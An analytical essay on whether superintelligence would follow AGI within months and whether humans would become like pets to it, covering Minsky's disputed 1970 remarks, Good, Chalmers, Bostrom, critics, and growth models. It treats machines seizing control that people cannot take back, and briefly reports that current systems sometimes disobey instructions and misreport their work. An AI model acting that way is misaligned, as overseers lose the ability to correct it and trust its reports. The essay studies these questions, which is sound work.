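# Superintelligence after AGI, and whether humans would be to it as pets are to people

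## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable human. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. People who write about the future of AI often make two claims together. One is that superintelligence will follow AGI within months or a few years. The other, the pet comparison, is that humans would then be to superintelligence as pets are to people. Either could be true without the other. Superintelligence could arrive quickly and stay under human control, or machines could gain power over people after a century of slow improvement.

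### Minsky's remarks in 1970

Both claims appear in the journalist Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, published in the American magazine *Life* on 20 November 1970. Darrach's main informant was Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research. By Darrach's account, Minsky expected that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed", reaching genius level in a few months, and its powers would be "incalculable" a few months after that.

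The remark about pets comes several pages later, in a passage about governments that put computers in charge of a national economy or of nuclear defences. "Once the computers got control," Minsky says, "we might never get it back." People would then survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The remark describes a good outcome only for a world in which people have already lost control.

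Darrach links the two quotations with reasoning from researchers at Project MAC, an MIT computing laboratory. They thought that a computer able to program computers would soon lead to one able to design a machine more intelligent than itself, and so on without end. The mathematician I. J. Good had already published a similar argument in 1965, and Samuel Butler had compared humans under machines to domestic animals in 1863.

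It is doubtful that Minsky said these things. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected the evidence. One historian of the field reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal of the quotations. Another reports that Minsky "vehemently denied" the forecast of three to eight years, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". None of the denials that Muehlhauser gathered is specifically about the line about pets, and in 2016 he was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal.

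Minsky's own writings from those years are optimistic but less specific. In 1961 Minsky wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". So the article is good evidence that both claims were circulating by 1970, but not of what Minsky believed. Its dates were wrong, and so was the 15-year estimate that other researchers gave Darrach as more realistic. Those failures did not test the forecast that a machine would go from average intelligence to genius in a few months, because that forecast was about what happens after AGI.

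### Where the lines fall

The term AGI began in technical papers, and its meaning has shifted since, as the science writer George Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), gives one of the more exact definitions. It sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and divides human cognition into ten abilities, following a model that psychologists built from a century of ability tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the score. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, which here means school and early university mathematics, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall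 and zero for memory would still have a kind of amnesia.

Other definitions measure other things, and the choice can decide the verdict. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition:

- Definitions that look only at performance on tasks supported the claim.
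- The ten-ability test did not, and neither did Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels, which grades both how well a system performs and how widely.
- Nor did the approach of the researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks.
- Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing labour.

Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and the individual verdicts are dated because they rely on sources from 2024 and 2025. The definitions still conflict. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Even a fixed test can leave room for argument, because the score can depend on the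 set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Some researchers reject defining AGI by comparison with humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no clear reference point, because people differ widely and there is no agreed set of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that human cognition is not general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. These are fair objections to any attempt to date the arrival of AGI. They matter less when asking what comes after it, because a rough threshold is enough for that question as long as it stays fixed.

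Two people who forecast months and decades between AGI and superintelligence may simply be using different definitions of AGI. If AGI means the level of a well-educated adult, the gap is wide, because such an adult cannot design a chip or run a drug trial, and a superintelligent system has to surpass the specialists in every field. If AGI means matching the best specialist in every field, very little separates it from superintelligence. A single system with all of that expertise already has a breadth that no human has, and its owners can run many copies of it at once, so "within months" is almost true by definition.

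Uneven ability complicates this further. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally. If so, AGI would arrive only when the last ability reached human level, and by then many of the others may be far above it. The remaining distance to superintelligence would be short because most of the progress had come before AGI, so the short gap would not be evidence that progress had sped up.

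### How people make AI systems better

The claim about speed depends on AI taking over AI research. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust, step by step, until the model does well on its training data. Researchers look for ways to make models better or cheaper. They start with an idea, such as a new network design, a different mix of data or a new way to reward correct answers. They write the code for it and test it on small models, because full-sized ones cost too much to use for every idea. The ideas that work go into a training run, the long computation that produces a full-sized model. A training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. The researchers then test the model and begin again.

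All of this needs compute, meaning the hardware and processing used to train AI systems, run them and test new ideas. These uses compete for the same chips, so a company that gives more chips to customers, or to AI systems that do research, has fewer left for experiments.

Algorithmic efficiency, written A in formulas, is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI performance. If 10,000 chips need 100 days to train a model to some score, and a better method gets there in 50 days on the same chips, A has doubled. The company can save the other 50 days of computing or use them to train a better model. A gain in A is therefore like getting more chips without anyone having to manufacture them. Chan and colleagues stress that a company can use improved software in its own research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

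Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven speed-up in which years' worth of AI progress happens in months or less. It does not imply infinite growth. A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

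Recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. Each discovery may make the next one harder to find, and if the difficulty grows faster than the AIs' research ability, progress slows even though machines do all the work. In a similar loop, engineers have long used better chips to run better tools for designing chips, but people still did much of the work, which kept the pace down. Chan and colleagues think AI research could differ because AI would take over a growing share of the work, and possibly all of it.

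### The steps in the joint claim

Put together, the two claims make a chain of six steps.

1. Someone builds AGI.
2. AGI takes over AI research from people.
3. AI progress then accelerates.
4. Progress continues until AI is far beyond human level in nearly every field.
5. The resulting systems have decisive power over people, who can no longer overrule them or switch them off.
6. The systems keep people and treat them kindly.

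The claim about speed needs the first four steps, and the pet comparison needs all six. The steps are less likely to all hold than they seem when someone tells them as a story. If, for illustration, each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the first four together would have a 41% chance and all six a 26% chance. Readers can do the same calculation with their own estimates.

Other routes also lead to superintelligence and to loss of control, so the product is not the overall chance of either. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" separately from AGI, as AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and say it could come before or after AGI. A system that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at much else might set off an acceleration before anyone had built AGI. Human-led research could also reach superintelligence slowly, without any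 acceleration. People can also hand over power to machines that are not superintelligent. Darrach's informants worried about this in 1970, when they expected economic planners and defence departments to delegate more and more decisions to computers for efficiency.

In December 2026, AI is far above most people in some kinds of work and below them in others. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old mathematical problem, in November, but that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. They sometimes disobey instructions and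 misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. Whether anyone has built AGI therefore depends on the definition. The automation of AI research is well under way but incomplete, and no public system exceeds the best humans across virtually all domains.

The easiest part of the chain to observe is how far AI can take over AI research. Experimenters can give the same research task to AI systems and human experts and compare the results, but a task that is easy to score may be unlike the daily work of a laboratory. Companies' own records cover that daily work, but companies decide what to publish, and Chan and colleagues find their reporting incomplete and uneven.

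Nobody has yet observed fully automated research, so the evidence on acceleration is less direct. Mathematical models show what would have to be true for progress to keep speeding up, and their numbers come from past data on research done by people. The evidence on how far progress would continue includes philosophical arguments about the limits of intelligence and the record of how quickly machines have moved past human level in particular fields, such as board games. Surveys and forecasts cover the whole path to superintelligence and add the judgement of people who know the field, but those people have mostly read the same studies, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

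No superintelligence exists yet, so we cannot observe its power or kindness directly. The history of how people have treated animals offers an analogy, but its usefulness depends on whether people's reasons for keeping pets would apply to machines. Researchers can test how current AI systems weigh human lives and interests, but far more capable successors might weigh them differently. Whether humans could accept the life of a well-treated pet is a question about freedom and welfare, which measuring AI systems cannot answer.

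## Philosophical arguments for and against a fast step to superintelligence

### Good's argument of 1965

Many later arguments for a fast step start from a short passage in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument from this definition has four steps.

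1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than any person.
3. So it could design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could do the same, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind.

I. J. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but his argument has gaps. A machine that designs better than people can't necessarily improve on itself, so step 3 also requires that people designed the first machine. Since that machine is an example of what human designers can do, a better designer should be able to do more. Even so, Good's definition compares the machine with "any man", meaning one person at a time, while large teams build today's AI systems. A machine could outdo each member of the team and still not outdo the team, at least until its owners ran many copies of it.

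Step 4 is weaker. Every machine might be able to design a better one, but with smaller improvements each time. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10% better, the next is 5% better than that one, the next 2.5%, and so on. The sequence never ends, but no machine in it is even 22% better than the first. To get an explosion, Good needed an assumption about how much extra design ability each gain in intelligence brings.

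The argument starts with a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything. Such a machine is already superintelligent, so the argument, read literally, is about what happens after superintelligence. Applying it to AGI requires a version that starts with a less capable machine.

### Chalmers's version and the proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that human-level AI will soon lead to superintelligence. He distinguishes human-level AI from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and from AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises: there will be human-level AI, it will soon lead to AI+, and AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, prevents people or machines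 from using their abilities. "Soon" means within decades. Chalmers thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable, but the argument does not depend on it.

Getting from human-level AI to AI+ requires only that people can extend the method that produced the AI, not that the AI can improve itself. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a human brain in software might also stop at human level, because a more exact simulation is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the premise that the method can be extended looks safer now than it did in 2010.

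Chalmers needs the missing assumption to get from AI+ to AI++. This assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system in a chain designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the chain. With the shrinking gains described above, the chain would never reach that level, however many generations it ran. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++.

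The evidence for it is thin. Chalmers points out that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design, and compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

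Both objections seem right, though Chalmers partly answers the second by restating the argument without the notion of intelligence. This version requires only that some ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself, and that other abilities improve with it. It suits current AI better, but it might still fail, because AI could become extraordinarily good at programming without becoming much better at running a drug trial or settling a strike. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help to optimise AI, from the "broad" ones on which most of its economic value depends.

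To argue that the step would be fast, Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than brains. An older argument, which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, relies on speed alone. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research and that the researchers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Within four years, computing speed would grow without limit, except for any limit set by physics.

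That works only if the whole research cycle speeds up along with the thinking. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. The generation time also matters a great deal for more modest growth. If each generation takes three months, roughly the length of a large training run, and increases ability by 10%, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, or just over twelve years. If each generation doubles ability instead, it takes seven generations, or less than two years.

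### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* puts the question in a form that allows for either answer:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design work that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that work it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. The formula is close to a definition, so the predictions come from what one assumes about the two quantities:

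- If people supply a constant amount of work and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence rises by the same amount each year.
- If the AI does the work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. That can still be slow. At 2% a year, as Thorstad points out, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years.
- If the AI does the work and recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, each doubling takes less time than the one before.
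- If the AI does the work but recalcitrance rises in step with its intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is no faster than in the first case. If recalcitrance rises more steeply still, progress slows down.

Bostrom's worked example assumes falling recalcitrance. In Thorstad's summary, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom justified the assumption with Moore's law, the trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. If the effort behind this doubling stayed roughly constant, each unit of improvement must have become easier. But an economic study that Thorstad cites found that the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

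Bostrom had other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. An AI might absorb the entire Library of Congress, its owners might give it more hardware, or a single software insight might be all that was missing. Thorstad accepts that the first two would help but sees no reason to think they would help enough, and he regards the last as a restatement of the hope it is meant to support. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff, but it does not refute the formula or rule out that recalcitrance is low for some reason Bostrom did not give.

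### The human range and the advantages of digital minds

One reason to expect a fast step might be that human level is not a natural place for progress to slow down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues this in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He says that all humans occupy a tiny region in the space of possible minds, partly because complex mental machinery must be common to the whole species. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to build on. On this view, Einstein had the same mental machinery as everyone else, in a brain of ordinary size and speed.

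The distance from an average person to a genius may be a small part of a scale of intelligence that runs from mice, past chimpanzees and people, to the limits set by physics. An AI improving steadily along that scale would pass through the human range quickly and keep going. Yudkowsky's example in the MIRI reply is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself Go without studying human games and within three days played far better than any person.

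The argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from the limits of human geniuses that no machine could do better, but it is weaker as an argument about speed. Nobody knows how distance on a scale of possible minds relates to research effort, so even a short stretch could take a lot of research to cross. Go is also an unusually favourable case, because its rules are fixed and a program can play millions of games against itself. Finding out whether a new training method works at full scale takes far more resources than playing a game of Go.

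Digital minds would have some advantages over human researchers even without greater insight, and the simplest is speed. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines running the minds of AI researchers a thousand times faster while they still have to wait for their experiments, and guesses that progress might go 50 times faster. The guess isn't based on data, but it shows that even a strong believer in an intelligence explosion expects waiting for experiments to cancel most of the speedup.

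Copying may matter more, because each new scientist spends some twenty years learning what others already know, whereas a company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it has and update every copy with what one learns. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, can also copy itself, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results. Human groups do this badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people who agreed on their moves through an online forum, guided by four chess masters. Some ability is lost when people pool their thinking, and Yudkowsky blames much of that loss on the slowness of human speech. Copies of one program might lose less, though they would tend to share the same blind spots.

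Copying also gives the proportionality thesis firmer support than the story about Turing did. If AIs doing research find a way to run on half the chips, their company can run twice as many of them. In models Ord describes, total AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency, so a gain in efficiency increases the research workforce proportionately, regardless of how, or whether, intelligence can be measured. Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. It is still an open question whether twice as many researchers can find the next improvement as quickly as the last one.

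### Do ideas become too hard to find?

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The hypothesis requires sustained, very fast growth, and fast growth usually does not last. For example, a well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite world population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

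Thorstad's main reason for expecting a slowdown is that researchers solve the easier problems first, much as people fishing in a pond that is never restocked catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not change this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

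The best reply is that rising difficulty slows progress only if it outpaces the growth of the workforce, and human workforces grow slowly. In the Moore's law example, chip research needed eighteen times the effort by the end of the period, but doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies capacity about three million times. Had the researchers been programs running on those chips, their numbers would have grown far faster than the difficulty of their work. This comparison overstates the case for a fast step, because chip research also needs factories and physical experiments, and because returns may be lower in AI software than in chips. Still, it shows that ideas getting harder to find is not enough to cause a slowdown. How much harder they get has to be measured, and economists' models express it as the returns to research effort, r.

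Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, a point that does not depend on the supply of ideas. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

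Whether growth in intelligence looks steady or explosive depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess and Go, players are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers warned that an argument for an intelligence explosion can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on the logarithm of that measure. Forecasts are more useful when they estimate what the systems could do, such as how long they would take to make a particular discovery, than when they estimate how many units of intelligence the systems would have.

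Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how far superintelligence is from AGI. His argument is strong against growth through many orders of magnitude and against AI as far above people as people are above mice, but much weaker against AI that greatly exceeds the best human specialists, because a few rounds of improvement may be enough to reach that level before returns fall.

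### Surroundings and bottlenecks

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argues against the idea that an AI could become vastly more intelligent by redesigning itself. Chollet holds that intelligence depends not only on a brain but also on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a particular set of problems. Children who grow up without human contact never properly acquire language, and a clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". Improving only the brain would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the factory to produce more. Chollet adds that people with exceptional IQs do not have exceptional power over their circumstances, and that it takes a civilisation, not an individual, to build an AI.

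Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. This argument fails because, as Yudkowsky answers in the MIRI reply, the real world is not a random draw from all possible problems. It has regularities, and a mind that can find many kinds of regularity will do well in many environments. For example, humans function on the Moon even though evolution did not prepare them for it, whereas octopuses do not.

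The point about surroundings deserves more weight, but a new AI system would not be like the child in the jungle. Language models learn from an enormous written record of human culture, and inside an AI company they have the code, the tools and the results of earlier experiments. They still cannot read the results of an experiment that nobody has run, which is also why Yudkowsky expected a speed-up of 50 times rather than 1,000.

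Chollet regards science as self-improving, since it produces tools that make for better science, but says its progress has been linear. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky points to world economic output as a self-reinforcing process that has grown exponentially, which is enough to refute Chollet's general claim that such processes cannot grow that way. However, Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science, and attributes its slow pace to human bureaucracies. If bureaucracies were the whole cause, AIs doing research might avoid the slowdown, but he gives no evidence that they are.

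Both sceptics stress bottlenecks. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, gives the arithmetic for a computer program, and it applies equally to research. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and one-tenth takes as long as before, the whole goes only ten times faster. This is a serious obstacle to growth without limit but less of an obstacle to a fast step. At ten times the old pace, five years of progress would take six months, which already counts as an intelligence explosion in the sense used here. If AI could not speed up half the work, progress would at most double in speed, so the size of that share matters a great deal.

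People also find ways round bottlenecks. Researchers who are short of compute can run smaller experiments or choose them more carefully. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, adds that better software is only one of three feedback loops. AI could also design better chips, and AI-controlled robots could build more chip factories. If a shortage of compute held up the software loop, the other two could eventually relieve it. But both are slow because they depend on making new hardware, so this argument supports an eventual explosion better than one within months of AGI.

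The most distant limits are physical. Thorstad notes that transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching its limits, though it calls this figure very uncertain. A limit that far away would not prevent a fast step, but a much nearer one might.

### Intelligence as a social product, and the pace of institutions

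Chollet concludes that there will be no intelligence explosion because intelligence is collective. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, start from nearly the same premise but conclude that an explosion has already begun. They argue that the great advances in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing and bureaucracy created institutions that could do things no member understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They think the next such advance will be a society of billions of people and many more AI agents, which will grow as a city does.

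Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside AI models. In earlier experiments, they found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work through hard problems by simulating a debate among several points of view. By strengthening the debate, they showed that it was responsible for part of the models' accuracy. The behavior emerged when training rewarded only correct answers.

This is evidence about how such models reason, and it counts against picturing superintelligence as a single giant mind. It doesn't count against a fast step, because a society whose members can copy themselves and divide up a task within minutes could change much faster than any human society. Yudkowsky says in the MIRI reply that it makes little difference whether there are a hundred agents or one, provided that they seem from outside to pursue goals coherently.

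Evans and colleagues also say that humans remain involved, which would limit at least some decisions to human speed. But their paper is partly a proposal for how to design institutions, and they don't explain why a company in a race would keep people in roles where they slowed it down.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, separate the question of whether AI could transform society from the question of whether obstacles outside the laboratory will slow its effects. People often merge the two. They answer yes to both, and expect the pace of the transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI capabilities improve. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI in this respect to electricity and the internet. Even if an AI designed a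 drug in an afternoon, the drug would still have to go through clinical trials and regulatory review, and doctors would have to start prescribing it.

This claim concerns AI's effects and could be true even if superintelligence arrived within months of AGI. A laboratory could have a superintelligent system while most hospitals were still using software from five years earlier. Organisational obstacles are likely to be weaker in AI research than elsewhere, because an AI company can rearrange its own work without outside approval. The company still depends on the wider economy for chips, electricity and money, so slow change there would hold back research to some extent.

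Kapoor and colleagues' point about institutions matters most for the pet comparison. If institutions gradually hand decisive power to AI systems, their slowness gives people time to object, but it would offer little protection if superintelligent systems could simply take that power.

### The quantities that decide

Argument alone can establish that a fast step to superintelligence is possible, and Thorstad does not deny this. He argues that it is improbable on present evidence, and that its advocates bear the burden of proof because the claim is extraordinary. That burden is heavier for the claim that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude than for the claim that AI will move well past the best specialists within a few years.

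But Good's "unquestionably" was wrong. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, even fully automated research need not lead to an explosion. Whether a fast step actually happens depends on several quantities that no amount of reasoning about the nature of intelligence can supply:

- The returns to research effort, which decide whether a growing AI workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of its work.
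- The share of AI research that AI cannot do or speed up, including experiments that have to wait for compute.
- The generation time, and how far it can shrink.
- The room for improvement above human level before returns collapse.
- The extent to which skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Without it, the result could be very efficient AI that was superhuman at little besides making AI.
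- The willingness of people, and of the AI systems themselves, to continue. Chalmers thought that a decision to stop was a likelier obstacle than any limit on intelligence.

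## Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion

Most models of an intelligence explosion calculate whether the AI research workforce would grow faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. They adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

Applied to AI research, Jones's equation is:

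Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, in this case algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is the speed at which it rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) is the effect of adding researchers who work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate.
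- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is above zero in these models.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, Ȧ/A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If the workforce stays the same size, growth slows as A rises. If β is 0.4, for example, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. Growth stays steady only if the workforce also grows, with A doubling λ/β times for each doubling of L. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, which economists estimate by comparing past growth in a technology with past growth in the effort behind it.

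An explosion becomes possible when AI replaces the human researchers. Total AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency, so L = C × A, where C is the compute that runs the AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

Ȧ = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

In a software intelligence explosion, C does not change, so the growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though machines do all the research.

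Ord uses r for the exponent, 1+λ−β, while in most other models it stands for the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the threshold is the same, but away from it the values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. Here r always means the ratio.

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more generally, in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in A increases Ȧ by more than 1%, counting every route by which A affects it. In the simple model, the direct route contributes 1−β, which is less than 1, and the route through AI labour contributes λ. In their richer model, the second route has two links, from efficiency to what AI systems can do and from there to new discoveries, and the strengths of the links multiply.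 If either link weakens, for instance because experiments run short of compute, the total can fall back below 1, so an acceleration can be temporary. Their rough calibration suggests that the loop is still too weak to start one.

### A worked example

Suppose that λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so that r = 1.5, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. In this model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. Here that ratio is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so the second doubling takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1. The lengths of the infinitely many doublings add up to about 93 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency.

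If the two values are swapped, r is about 0.67 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Progress becomes very slow but never stops.

If each generation of AI systems doubles efficiency and takes at least three months to produce the next, the doubling time cannot fall below three months. The model with r = 1.5 reaches this floor after ten doublings, and growth is exponential from then on. At month 93, when efficiency would be infinite without the floor, it is roughly 200,000 times its starting level.

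| Gain in efficiency | r = 0.67 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.5, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 32 times | 81 months | 60 months | 46 months | 46 months |
| 1,024 times | 242 months | 120 months | 70 months | 70 months |
| about 33,000 times | 565 months | 180 months | 81 months | 85 months |
| about 1 million times | 1,211 months | 240 months | 87 months | 100 months |

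Even with r above 1, the step from AGI to superintelligence can be slow. In this example, a thousandfold gain takes almost six years. The parameter r determines how the doubling time changes, and for a given r, the total time is proportional to the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling took one month instead of 12, the whole series would end in less than eight months, although a three-month minimum doubling time would then apply from the start. Superintelligence could follow AGI within months only if AI research were very fast as soon as AI took it over, whatever happened to the pace afterwards.

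### Why the curve need not become vertical

Mathematicians use "singularity" for the point where a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects a literal one. The usual view is that the equation fits for a while, and then some factor it leaves out takes over before that date. Ord finds that the singularity depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, improvement comes in steps, because a new system has to exist before it can help build the next.

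If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to efficiency, so efficiency is still finite on that date, however large the gains. For a singularity, the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. This happens in Solomonoff's example, where each generation takes half as long as the last. If the generations instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity.

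The only other condition is that capability must keep rising past every finite level, and adding a fixed amount each generation is enough to meet it. Ord's examples show how much weaker this condition is than the one on generation times. A system that multiplied its ability by an astronomically growing factor in each generation would have no singularity if its generation times shrank slightly too slowly. There would be a singularity even if a system gained less ability in each generation, provided that its generation times shrank fast enough and its gains did not shrink too fast.

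Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first doubles ability, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. After two years, ability is about 69 billion times its starting level. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but ability stays finite at every point in time. In the continuous version of the model, only a narrow family of equations produces such growth. One is Ȧ = A × log A, which might apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. When improvement comes in steps and the generation time has a floor, such growth normally results whenever the gain per generation rises more than in proportion to ability. If the gain rises only in proportion to ability, growth is exponential.

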